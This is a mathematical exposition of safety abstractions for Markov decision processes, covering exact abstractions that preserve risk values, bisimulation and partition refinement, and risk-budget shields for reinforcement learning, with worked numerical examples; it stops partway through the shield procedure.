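# Safety abstractions of Markov decision processes: exact preservation of safety values and error bounds for approximate models

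## Markov decision processes, safety values and abstract models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system whose behavior depends partly on an agent's actions and partly on chance. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action. Researchers use MDPs in planning, program verification and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. In all three fields, realistic models are very large, and nobody knows all of their probabilities. One response is a safety abstraction, which replaces the MDP with a smaller model that keeps only what affects whether something bad happens. The abstraction is useful to the extent that conclusions about the smaller model also hold for the system.

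A finite MDP has a finite set S of states, one of which is initial. Each state s has a nonempty finite set A(s) of enabled actions. For each action a in A(s), P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when a is taken in s. A labelling function L assigns to each state the elementary facts that hold there, such as "valve open" or "collision". Most formulations in reinforcement learning also include a reward, which is not needed for safety analysis. In the simplest case, the labels only divide the states into safe and unsafe, and U denotes the set of unsafe states.

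A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may randomize and may depend on the whole history. It is memoryless and deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. A policy and a starting state together determine the probability of every event, including the event that the run ever enters U.

### The risk value as a least fixed point

The risk value β(s) is the least probability, over all policies, of ever reaching U from s. The safety value is 1 − β(s), the greatest achievable probability of staying safe forever. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, characterise β as the smallest solution of the Bellman equation:

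β(s) = 1 if s is in U, and otherwise β(s) = min over a in A(s) of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator B, which turns any function v from S to [0, 1] into a new function Bv. A solution of the equation is a fixed point of B, a function with Bv = v.

The word "smallest" is necessary because the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. Let x and y be safe states, where the only action in x leads to y and the only action in y leads back to x. The run never reaches an unsafe state, so both risk values are 0. But the Bellman equation requires only that β(x) = β(y), so (0.7, 0.7) is a solution as well as (0, 0). With a discount factor γ below 1, the solution would be unique, because the equations β(x) = γβ(y) and β(y) = γβ(x) give β(x) = γ²β(x), whose only solution is 0. The probability of ever reaching a state involves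 no discount, so we have to choose among the solutions.

The risk value β is the least fixed point of B. To prove this, let β₀ be 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, and let βₙ₊₁ = Bβₙ. By backward induction, βₙ(s) is the least probability of reaching U from s within n steps. These functions increase with n to a limit v, which is a fixed point. Any other fixed point w satisfies β₀ ≤ w, and since B preserves order, βₙ ≤ w for every n, so v ≤ w. Every policy reaches U with probability at least v, because ever reaching U is at least as likely as reaching it within n steps, for every n. The memoryless policy that picks a minimising action for v in every state reaches U within n steps with probability at most v. This holds for n = 0 and, by induction, for every n, so the policy's probability of ever reaching U is also at most v. Hence β = v, and this memoryless deterministic policy attains it.

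The last step of the proof needs only Bv ≤ v, not equality, so any function v with this property, called an inductive value function, is an upper bound on the risk value. Safety claims need an upper bound, but the standard algorithm, value iteration, computes β₀, β₁, β₂ and so on, which approach the risk value from below. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) stress in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that the usual stopping rule, which halts when successive values barely change, has no formal relation to the remaining error. In their five-state example, the maximum probability of reaching a goal is 0.5, but value iteration with a tolerance of 0.05 stops at 0.42.

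One could also iterate downwards from 1, but in the two-state loop such an iteration never changes the values. The loop is an end component, a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever and travel from any state to any other. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) recalls that without end components the fixed point is unique and iteration from any starting vector converges to it. End components are easy to handle for minimum probabilities, because an agent that can circle among safe states forever has risk 0. One may therefore merge all such components into a single safe sink. Hartmanns and Kaminski describe a variant that first finds every state with risk 0 and fixes its value at 0. The search depends only on which transitions have positive probability (the graph of the model), not on how large the probabilities are.

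### Horizons and policies

The risk value covers an infinite horizon. Many applications use a finite horizon, and the functions βₙ above are exactly the finite-horizon risk values. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, rates each action by the maximum probability of avoiding a violation for the next k steps.

 

These notions of risk can give very different values for the same system. Suppose a machine has only one safe state and fails from it with probability 0.01 at each step, whatever the agent does. The risk of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, within 10 steps, about 0.63 within 100 steps, and 1 over an unlimited future. A discounted criterion, which counts a failure at step t with weight γᵗ, gives 0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ), which is about 0.083 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.50 for γ = 0.99. The discounted value is the probability that the machine fails before an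 independent clock stops the run, where the clock stops it with probability 1 − γ at each step. This is a sensible measure if runs really end that way, but otherwise it understates the risk of late failures.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give two reasons for using a finite horizon: the long-run probability of a violation is often one, and the errors of a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. The drawback appears in their experiments with the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player must avoid ghosts. With three or four ghosts, even when the shield looked ten steps ahead, the player was encircled before finishing most games. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) keep the undiscounted, unbounded criterion for safety and discount only the reward. Because of this mismatch, a memoryless policy that is best for reward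 among the safe ones may not exist, so they allow policies that depend on the history.

The probability of harm depends on the policy that chooses the actions as well as on the horizon. Suppose that at a junction, driving slowly leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and driving fast with probability 0.4, and that the run otherwise ends safely. The minimum risk over all policies is 0.1, the maximum is 0.4, and a driver who chooses by tossing a fair coin has a risk of 0.25. The gap is also wide in a four-state example from *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), where the minimum probability of reaching the target from one state is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

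The risk value is the optimistic one of the three, because it is the risk when the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. If β at the initial state is at most p, some policy keeps the risk within p, but a given policy may exceed it. Jansen and colleagues rate an action by the least risk that remains after it, and they note that a sequence of bad choices later on may still violate the requirement with high probability. Verification often uses the greatest risk instead, treating the choices as those of an adversary or an unknown environment.

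### From temporal logic to bad states

Many safety requirements concern sequences of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Knowing only that the valve is open is not enough to tell whether closing it now would break the rule. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules with operators for "always", "next" and "until". An LTL formula is a safety formula if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. For every safety formula there is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many memory states, that reads the labels of a run one by one and is in an accepting state exactly when it has read a bad prefix. The states of the product of the MDP and the automaton are pairs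 (s, q) of an MDP state and a memory state. An action moves s to s′ with the old probability P(s, a, s′), and the automaton moves from q to the memory state determined by the label L(s′). A run violates the formula exactly when its pair reaches an accepting q, so the problem is again whether a run reaches a bad state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines its unsafe set in this way. The product can have as many states as the number of MDP states times the number of automaton states.

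### Abstraction maps, cells and distances

An abstraction map α sends each concrete state to an abstract state. The concrete states that share an abstract state form a cell. For example, suppose a robot patrols a ledge, with three states (left, right and fallen) and one action, patrol. The robot cannot leave the fallen state, and the other transition probabilities are as follows.

| From | to left | to right | to fallen |
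|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Let α send left and right to the abstract state "up", and fallen to "down". The cells are {left, right} and {fallen}. The probability of moving to a cell is the sum of the probabilities of moving to its members, so the robot stays up with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 from left and 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 from right. Because these are equal, there is a well-defined quotient model in which "up" leads to "up" with probability 0.9 and to "down" with probability 0.1. The risk within three steps is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 in both models. If the robot fell from right with probability 0.3 instead, no single probability of falling would be correct for both states in the cell. An abstraction is exact when the states in each cell have the same probabilities of moving to each cell, the same labels and the same enabled actions.

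Total variation distance can measure the disagreement between models that agree only roughly. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. On a finite set, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each element. The two rows of the table differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so their distance is 0.3, which is also the difference between their probabilities for the event "the robot is on the left". After the merger, both rows become (0.9, 0.1) and the distance is 0. Merging states cannot increase the distance, because every event about cells is also an event about states.

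Suppose an engineer estimates the chance of a fall as 0.12 instead of 0.1. The modelled row is then (0.88, 0.12), at distance 0.02 from the true one. The largest such distance over all states and actions is the one-step error η of the abstract model. Total variation suits safety analysis because it also limits errors in expected values. If a function f takes values between 0 and 1, its expectations under two distributions differ by at most the distance between them. This is because the expectation of f is the average, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that f exceeds t, and each of those probabilities changes by at most the distance. If f is the three-step risk, which is 0.271 for "up" and 1 for "down", the true four-step risk is 0.9 × 0.271 + 0.1 = 0.3439. Using the engineer's estimate for the first step gives 0.88 × 0.271 + 0.12 = 0.3585. The difference is about 0.015, which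 is within the limit of 0.02.

### Reasons to abstract, and the origin of the term

The plainest reason to use an abstract model is the size of the full one. In PAC-MAN, the score depends on which dots the player has already eaten, and the number of combinations doubles with every dot. Whether a ghost catches the player depends only on their positions. By leaving out the dots, Jansen and colleagues reduced one maze from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to roughly 10¹². That was still too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and solved many smaller models of about a million states. This took about six hours for their largest maze.

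The other reason is that the designer may know only part of the model. The designer of the water tank knows that the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and that the outflow is between 0 and 1. These ranges are enough for the rule that the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The designer doesn't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so a learning agent has to find that out.

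Alshiekh and colleagues turn such partial knowledge into an automaton with roughly one state for each litre of water. They call an automaton an abstraction of an MDP if every sequence of actions and observations that the MDP can produce keeps the automaton within its safe states. From this automaton and the safety specification they compute a shield, a component that restricts an agent's choices so that the specification holds. Their abstraction contains no probabilities. Actions that are safe against everything the automaton permits are also safe in the tank, but the automaton may permit behaviour that never occurs in the tank, and the shield then forbids harmless actions.

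Jansen and colleagues restore the probabilities by building an MDP, the safety-relevant quotient, from the positions of the player and the ghosts and a learned model of how each ghost moves. The learned model groups the player's positions into zones, such as near or far, and assumes that a ghost behaves similarly throughout a zone. The quotient is only as accurate as this assumption. For a related setting, in which safety means a limit on expected total cost, *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) states the general requirement that its abstraction preserve the expected cost of a policy. An expected cost is a probability of harm only if the cost is 1 on the first entry into an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

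Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explicitly define "safety abstraction" in their 2026 paper and trace the practice back to the 2017 work on shielding. Their abstraction map groups states into cells so that states in the same cell have the same labels, enabled actions and probabilities of moving to each cell. The definition also covers robust MDPs, in which each state-action pair has a set of possible transition distributions instead of one.

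Not all papers use that definition of abstraction. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), the abstraction is a finite-state system that an algorithm learns from the agent's own runs, and the safety theorem applies once the learned system is in fact an abstraction of the true one. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) uses the word for a model that keeps every state and replaces each distribution with its support, the set of outcomes with positive probability. For the robot on the ledge, the support includes a fall whether its probability is 0.1 or one in a billion, so this kind of abstraction can be used to prove that a fall is impossible but not that it is unlikely.

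## Exact safety abstractions and the proof that they preserve safety values

When an abstraction is exact, the safety value of each abstract state equals the safety value of every concrete state in its cell. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define exact abstractions for robust MDPs in the appendix of their 2026 paper, but the definition is easier to follow first for an ordinary MDP.

Let Ξ be a set of abstract states, and let α map S onto Ξ, so that every cell contains at least one concrete state. Write P(s, a, C) for the probability of moving from s into a set C of states. The map α is an exact safety abstraction if any two states s and t in the same cell have the same labels and the same enabled actions, and if

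P(s, a, C) = P(t, a, C) for every enabled action a and every cell C.

The two states may still differ in how they spread this probability over the members of C.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries a parcel that is either red or blue, and sometimes exchanges it for another on the way. The robot is in the aisle, on a ledge, in the depot or fallen, so with two parcel colours there are eight states. In the aisle it can take a short route or a long one. The short route always leads to the ledge, where the only action is to cross. Whatever the parcel's colour, the robot then reaches the depot with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. The depot and fallen states are final. The long route has the following probabilities.

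| From | aisle, red | aisle, blue | depot, red | depot, blue | fallen, red | fallen, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aisle, red | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| aisle, blue | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 |

The total variation distance between these two rows is 0.45. The possible outcomes also differ, because a robot that sets out with a blue parcel never falls with a red one. But if we sum the probabilities over the colours, both rows become 0.4 for the aisle, 0.57 for the depot and 0.03 for a fall. The map that drops the colour is therefore exact, as long as no label mentions it. If the safety rule said that a red parcel must never cross the ledge, "red" would have to be a label, and the red and blue states would belong to different cells.

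The quotient model has state set Ξ, and its initial state is the abstract state whose cell contains the concrete initial state. Each abstract state ξ has the labels and enabled actions that all members of its cell share. The transition probability P̄(ξ, a, ξ′) is the probability that action a leads from a member of ξ's cell into the cell of ξ′, which is the same for every member. The warehouse quotient has four states instead of eight.

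The savings are larger in the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In one, an agent streams media through a buffer while a danger level must not rise above 20. With the slow setting, the danger level falls by one with probability 0.5 and rises by one with probability 0.4. With the fast setting, it rises with probability 0.8. The buffer affects the reward but not these probabilities, and dropping it reduces 44,440 combinations of danger level, buffer and time to 2,222 combinations of danger level and time. In their version of PAC-MAN, each placement of player and ghost allows up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements of coins. The abstraction without coins has 4,624 states.

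### The definition for robust MDPs

In a robust MDP, an adversary picks one of the possible distributions at every step. Summing the probabilities of the concrete states in each cell turns a distribution over states into a distribution over cells. The definition now requires that, for every action, the adversary can choose from the same set of distributions over cells at any two states in the same cell. If each set has only one element, this is the condition for ordinary MDPs. Infinite state spaces also require a measurability condition.

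Suppose that the chance of a fall on the long route is uncertain. If the robot starts with a red parcel, it falls and ends up with a red parcel with probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and falls and ends up with a blue one with probability between 0.01 and 0.02. If it starts with a blue parcel, it never falls and ends up with a red one, but it falls and ends up with a blue one with probability between 0.02 and 0.05. In both cases, it still stays in the aisle with probability 0.4 and reaches the depot with the remaining probability. The total probability of a fall ranges from 0.02 to 0.05 from both states, so the map is still exact. If the range for the blue parcel were 0.03 to 0.05, the worst-case probability of a fall would still be 0.05, but the abstraction would no longer be exact.

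The definition treats the set for each state and action separately, so the adversary's choice for one state-action pair does not limit its choices for others. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that this independence makes dynamic programming efficient. If choices in different states constrain each other, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general.

### Why the risk values are equal

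Let B̄ be the Bellman operator of the quotient model and β̄ its risk value. Labels determine which states are unsafe, so each cell is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For any function v from Ξ to [0, 1], let v∘α be the function on S that gives each state s the value v(α(s)). The proof rests on one identity:

B(v∘α) = (B̄v)∘α.

In words, one can first copy the abstract values to the concrete states and then apply the concrete Bellman operator, or apply the abstract operator first and copy the result, and the outcome is the same. For an unsafe state, both sides are 1. For a safe state s and an action a, group the terms of the expected value by cell:

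Σ P(s, a, s′) v(α(s′)) = Σ P̄(α(s), a, ξ′) v(ξ′).

The sum over concrete states on the left equals the sum over abstract states on the right because v is constant on each cell and the probabilities within the cell of ξ′ add up to P̄(α(s), a, ξ′). Since s and α(s) have the same enabled actions, the minima over actions are equal too.

Now run value iteration in both models. It starts from β₀ and β̄₀, which are 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones, so β₀ = β̄₀∘α. If βₙ = β̄ₙ∘α for some n, the identity gives

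βₙ₊₁ = B(β̄ₙ∘α) = (B̄β̄ₙ)∘α = β̄ₙ₊₁∘α.

By induction on n, the n-step risk of each state s equals the abstract n-step risk of its cell α(s). Letting n → ∞ gives β(s) = β̄(α(s)) for every s, so the safety values also agree.

In the warehouse, the risk from the ledge is 0.1. For the aisle, value iteration gives a risk of 0 within one step, 0.03 within two, 0.042 within three and 0.0468 within four. The three-step value is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.042 for a red parcel and 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.042 for a blue one. In the limit, the risk r of always taking the long route satisfies r = 0.03 + 0.4r, so r = 0.05. This is below the short route's risk of 0.1, so the risk value of the aisle is 0.05 for both colours.

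The proof has to follow the iterations from their starting point because the risk value is the smallest solution of the concrete Bellman equation, which can have other solutions. Showing only that β̄∘α solves the equation would be quicker, but it would not prove that β̄∘α is the smallest solution.

The identity also transfers certificates from the quotient model to the concrete model. If v is an inductive value function of the quotient model, meaning that B̄v ≤ v, then B(v∘α) ≤ v∘α, so v∘α is an inductive value function of the concrete model. For example, let v be 0.06 for the aisle, 0.1 for the ledge, 0 for the depot and 1 for a fall. The long route gives the aisle 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.054, which is below 0.06, and the other three values don't change. Checking four numbers therefore certifies a risk of at most 0.06 for both aisle states. The concrete model may be infinite, which Hamel-De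 le Court and colleagues allow in their theorems as long as the abstract model is finite.

For robust MDPs, the Bellman operator takes the largest expected value over the adversary's set and then the smallest over actions. The expected value of v∘α depends only on the distribution over cells. Two states in the same cell have the same set of such distributions, so their largest expected values are equal and the identity still holds. In the uncertain warehouse, the adversary always picks 0.05 for the chance of a fall. The long route then has a worst-case risk of 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.083, and is still the better route.

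An exact abstraction also works for safety formulas that need an automaton. Because the automaton reads only labels, which depend only on the cell, the map that sends (s, q) to (α(s), q) is an exact abstraction of the product, and the argument above still applies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this form of the equality of risk values as a known fact in one of their proofs. The designer can therefore build the quotient once and combine it with the automaton of any safety formula over the same labels.

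### Matching policies

The equality of risk values concerns the safest policies. An agent that also pursues a reward will usually follow another policy, and its choices may depend on details that the abstraction drops. For an ordinary MDP, exactness still guarantees that every concrete policy π has an abstract policy π̄ with the same risk.

An abstract history ĥ lists the abstract states and actions of a run so far. Several concrete histories may have the same abstract history. We define π̄(a | ĥ) as the conditional probability that π picks a next, given that the run so far has abstract history ĥ. π̄ can pick any enabled action if ĥ has probability zero under π.

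Under π in the concrete model and π̄ in the quotient model, every abstract history has the same probability. Both models start in the same abstract state. Suppose the claim holds for a history ĥ that ends in ξ. The concrete probability that the run has abstract history ĥ and continues with action a into the cell C of ξ′ is

Σ Pr(h) π(a | h) P(last(h), a, C),

where the sum runs over the concrete histories h behind ĥ, and last(h) is the final state of h. These final states all lie in the same cell, so by exactness the last factor is P̄(ξ, a, ξ′) for each of them and can be taken out of the sum. The remaining sum is Pr(ĥ) π̄(a | ĥ), by the definition of π̄. The product of the two is the probability of the longer history in the quotient model, which completes the induction.

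It follows that π and π̄ give the same probability to every event that depends only on labels, including ever reaching an unsafe state. Conversely, an agent can follow any abstract policy in the concrete model by using only the abstract history, and the risk is the same. The two models therefore have the same set of achievable risks, so the abstraction preserves both the least and the greatest risk.

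The abstract policy may need memory even if the concrete one has none. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the short route whenever its parcel is red and the long route whenever it is blue, and starts in the aisle with a blue parcel. This policy is memoryless, and its risk r satisfies r = 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2r, so r = 0.0625. The abstract policy, which ignores colour, first takes the long route with probability 1. If the robot is still in the aisle afterwards, its parcel is red with probability 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the abstract policy now takes the short route with probability 0.5. The risk y at that point satisfies y = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.03 + 0.4y), so y = 0.08125. The risk from the start is therefore 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.08125 = 0.0625, equal to r.

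The abstract policy needs less memory if only the total risk has to match. A memoryless abstract policy that takes the short route with probability 1/6 whenever the robot is in the aisle also has a risk of 0.0625. But it sometimes enters the ledge on the first step, which the concrete policy never does, so some histories have different probabilities under the two policies.

Simão and colleagues use a similar match in the linear program that computes their policies. For each time step, the program requires that the abstract probability of being in a cell and taking an action equal the sum of the concrete probabilities over that cell. These probabilities alone determine the expected cost. In their six-state example, the first step leads to one state with probability p and to another with probability 1 − p, and the abstraction merges the two. In both states, action a costs 1 and action b costs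 nothing, but a earns a reward only in the first state and b only in the second. If the expected cost may be at most c, the best policy takes a with probability c/p in the first state and never in the second. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, it takes a with probability 0.4 in the first state. The matching abstract policy takes a with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.2, equal to the limit.

In a robust MDP, the conditional probabilities that define π̄ can depend on the adversary's choices, so there may be no single abstract policy that matches π against every adversary. The Bellman argument still proves that the best worst-case risks are equal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same kind of averaging in robust MDPs to remove a controller's private memory. There it works against all adversaries at once, because the adversary sees only the public history and cannot react to the private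 memory.

### Bisimulation, lumpability and homomorphisms

The condition on cells is much older than the term "safety abstraction". For a Markov chain, which is an MDP with one action in each state, it is called lumpability. A chain is lumpable with respect to a partition of its states if the sequence of cells is itself a Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution. This holds exactly when, for any two cells, all states in the first have the same probability of moving to the second, and likewise for moves within a cell. Even when an abstraction of an MDP is exact, some policies can produce chains that are not lumpable. When the warehouse robot chooses its route by colour, for example, the aisle state with a red parcel always leads to the ledge and the one with a blue parcel never does. This is why the matching policy needed memory.

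Larsen and Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in 1991 for systems in which an outside party chooses actions and the outcomes are random. A probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation under which related states have, for every action, the same probability of moving to each equivalence class. If related states must also have the same labels, the classes are the cells of an exact safety abstraction. The two notions then differ only in whether they are defined by a relation between states or by a map.

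Givan, Dean and Greig brought the idea to planning as model minimization, which merges all bisimilar states, solves the smaller MDP and uses its policy in the original. In *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction*, Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues (2025) credit that work with the insight that merging bisimilar states loses nothing needed for control. They consider exact equivalence too rigid for most applications, because real systems are seldom exactly alike, so they develop a theory of distances between states instead.

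Ravindran and Barto's MDP homomorphisms can match actions with different names, whereas exact safety abstractions match actions only by name. For example, two states on a narrow bridge may differ only in whether the gap in the railing is on the left or the right. Stepping left is dangerous only in the first state, and stepping right only in the second. An exact safety abstraction must therefore keep the states separate, but a homomorphism can pair "left" in one with "right" in the other and merge them. The risk values remain equal because the Bellman operator minimises over all actions, regardless of their names. Anyone who applies a result from the smaller model must then translate the actions back, and the translation depends on the concrete state.

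### What changes without the reward

Both model minimization and MDP homomorphisms require merged states to agree on rewards as well. A safety abstraction drops this requirement, and dropping it accounts for most of the reduction in the PAC-MAN example. Two states that differ only in whether the next square holds a coin give different rewards for the same move, so an abstraction that preserved rewards could not ignore the coins.

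Such a model can't be used to solve the agent's actual task, an objection that El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) raise against the earlier abstraction by Jansen and colleagues in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*. Their own abstract model, for teams of agents, includes the reward. They generate joint policies in it, check them against safety constraints with a model checker, and let the agents learn only behaviour that is consistent with a policy that passed. They use a bisimulation to show that formulas of PCTL, a logic for statements such as "capture has probability below 0.15", carry over between the abstract and the original model. Simão and colleagues instead compute the policy in the full model and use the abstract one only to test whether that policy is safe. The reward information that an exact safety abstraction leaves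 out becomes important when the abstraction restricts a learning agent, which the next section discusses.

Simão and colleagues use a condition called cost-model irrelevance. Two states may share a cell if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of moving to each cell, so the cost takes the place of the labels. Comparing the two conditions requires expressing the risk as a cost. In one of their proofs, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assign each action a cost equal to the probability that it leads to a bad state in the next step, and zero cost once a bad state has been reached. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

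With this cost, the condition of Simão and colleagues allows more merging than an exact safety abstraction does. In the warehouse, taking the long route has cost 0.03 and crossing the ledge has cost 0.1. Once the robot is in the depot or has fallen, it stays there at no further cost, so these two positions can form one cell called "finished". The quotient has three states, and always taking the long route still has an expected total cost of 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05. An exact safety abstraction must keep the depot and the fall apart because their labels differ. Merging them preserves the expected total cost, but evaluating a formula about what happens after a fall would require the labels.

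### Finding an exact abstraction

If variables describe the states, a designer can often find an exact abstraction without listing the states. Simão and colleagues start with the variables on which the cost directly depends. They add every variable that influences one of these in a single step, under any action, then every variable that influences the additions, and so on until nothing new appears. The abstraction keeps the variables in this set and drops the rest. Suppose a parcel's weight affects whether the robot falls, and the parcel's material affects how much it will weigh after rain. Then the abstraction keeps both weight and material, although material has no direct effect on falls. In the worst case, every variable influences the cost directly or indirectly, so the abstraction cannot drop any of them.

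This method can drop a variable but cannot merge two values of a variable it keeps, so the result is not always the smallest possible. Partition refinement does find the smallest. It starts with the coarsest partition that respects labels and enabled actions. It then splits a cell whose states differ in their probability of moving to some current cell under some action, keeping together only states with equal probabilities. It repeats this until no cell needs splitting. Each split adds at least one cell, so a model with |S| states needs at most |S| − 1 splits.

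The final partition is exact, because otherwise there would be another split. It is also the coarsest exact partition. Let E be any exact partition. Each cell of E lies within a single cell of the initial partition, because states in the same cell of E share labels and actions. Suppose this is still true at some later stage, so that each current cell is a union of cells of E. Two states in the same cell of E have the same probability of moving to each cell of E, and therefore to each current cell, so the next split does not separate them. By induction, the final partition never separates two states that some exact abstraction merges.

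A four-state example shows how the procedure runs. The model has one action and four states: s₁, s₂, an unsafe state and a safe state. The last two are final. State s₁ always moves to s₂, which moves to the unsafe state or the safe state with probability 1/2 each. The first partition has two cells, one for the unsafe state and one for the other three. The probability of moving into the unsafe cell is 1/2 from s₂ and 0 from s₁ and the safe state, so the procedure gives s₂ its own cell. The probability of moving into that new cell is 1 from s₁ and 0 from the safe state, so the procedure separates these two as well. Each cell now contains a single state, so the smallest exact abstraction of this model is the model itself.

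The main limitation of partition refinement is that it needs the concrete model. For a system with 10⁵⁰ states, no one can write down the first partition state by state. The procedure also separates unsafe states that go on to behave differently, which is unnecessary if behaviour after a failure doesn't matter. To avoid this, one can make all unsafe states final, with the same single action, before starting.

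### Merging states of equal risk

Exactness is sufficient but not necessary for preserving the risk value. Suppose a state u always leads to a state that fails in the next step with probability 1/2 and is otherwise permanently safe. Another state v leads with probability 1/2 to a state that always fails in the next step, and is otherwise permanently safe. Both u and v have a risk of 0 within one step and 1/2 within two or more. An exact abstraction cannot merge them because their successors behave differently, but merging them would not change the risk.

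Merging states just because they have the same risk value can change the risk. In the four-state model, s₁ and s₂ both have risk 1/2, since s₁ always moves to s₂. They have different transitions, so we have to choose which ones the merged state m takes. If m takes the transitions of s₁, it returns to itself with probability 1. A run from m then never reaches the unsafe state, and the risk is 0 instead of 1/2.

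Simão and colleagues and El Mqirmi and colleagues both define abstract transitions as weighted averages over the members of a cell. With an exact abstraction the weights make no difference, but here they do. Give s₂ the weight w and s₁ the weight 1 − w. The merged state then stays where it is with probability 1 − w and becomes unsafe with probability w/2, so its risk r satisfies

r = w/2 + (1 − w)r.

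For every positive w, the only solution is r = 1/2. At w = 0 the equation becomes r = r, which every number solves, and the risk value is the smallest solution, 0. The true value 1/2 still solves the merged model's Bellman equation, but it is no longer the least solution.

The earlier proof fails at its first step in this example. The risk within one step is 0 for s₁ and 1/2 for s₂, so value iteration is not constant on the merged cell. This suggests an intermediate condition, that states are merged only if their risks agree for every finite number of steps. In a model with one action per state, this condition is sufficient for any choice of weights. If the n-step risks of the merged and original models agree, then the (n + 1)-step risk of a merged state is a weighted average of the original (n + 1)-step risks of its members, which are all equal. The states u and v above satisfy this condition,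 but s₁ and s₂ do not.

When the agent has a choice of actions, merging states by risk value can also make the risk too high. On the bridge with the gaps in the railing, suppose a step towards the gap is fatal and a step away from it leads to permanent safety. Both states have risk 0, because the agent can always step away. If a model merges them with equal weights, each action leads to a fall with probability 1/2, so the merged state has risk 1/2. Requiring the states in a cell to have the same remaining risk after each action, not just the best one, prevents this.

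This stronger condition, that all states in a cell have the same discounted risk after each action, is sufficient for a discounted criterion. The merged model averages these equal risks, which leaves them unchanged, so the original values also solve its Bellman equation. When γ is below 1, the Bellman operator multiplies the largest difference between any two functions by at most γ. It leaves solutions unchanged, so the difference between two solutions must be 0 and the equation has only one solution. The original values are therefore the values of the merged model for any weights, including zeros. Without discounting, the condition does not solve the problem with s₁ and s₂, which satisfy it because each has only one action and the risk after it is the same for both.

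Discounting also gives s₁ and s₂ different values. The discounted risk is γ/2 from s₂ and γ²/2 from s₁, because failure comes one step later from s₁. For γ = 0.9 these are 0.45 and 0.405, so an engineer who merges only states of equal value would keep them separate. For γ = 0.99 they are 0.495 and about 0.490, and an engineer who treats differences below 0.005 as rounding error would merge them. With the transitions of s₁, the merged model would again have a risk of 0. The guarantee that Anwer and colleagues prove for merging nearly equivalent states also weakens as γ approaches 1. For a tolerance ε in their distance between states, the loss in discounted value is at most 2ε / (1 − γ), a bound that grows without limit.

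## Constraining an agent with an exact abstraction

A shield can use an exact abstraction to keep a reward-seeking agent within a risk limit while it acts. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. If some risk is acceptable, it is not obvious which actions should count as safe.

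In an example from the survey, an agent passes through four states in a row. In each, action A always leads to the next state, while B leads there with probability 0.9 and to a bad state with probability 0.1. If the total risk may be at most 0.1, the agent can take B at most once. B is therefore acceptable in the second state if the agent took A in the first, but not if it took B. A shield that depends only on the current state must treat both cases the same. Allowing B everywhere lets the risk reach 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, while forbidding it everywhere rules out policies that respect the limit.

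### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by attaching a risk budget to the state, a number between 0 and 1 that limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state from then on. The budget starts at p, the greatest risk the designer accepts. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended the method to robust MDPs and proved guarantees for the case where the shield reads only the abstract state.

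The shield requires an inductive value function c of the quotient model. This function serves as a certificate because c(ξ) is an upper bound on the risk value of the abstract state ξ.

1. In abstract state ξ with budget y, the agent chooses an action a and proposes a budget b(ξ′) for every abstract state ξ′.
2. The shield checks that b(ξ′) ≥ c(ξ′) for every ξ′.
3. The shield checks that the expected next budget, Σ P̄(ξ, a, ξ′) b(ξ′), is at most y. If the agent randomises, this average includes its own random choice.
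4. The system moves to some ξ′, and b(ξ′) becomes the current budget.

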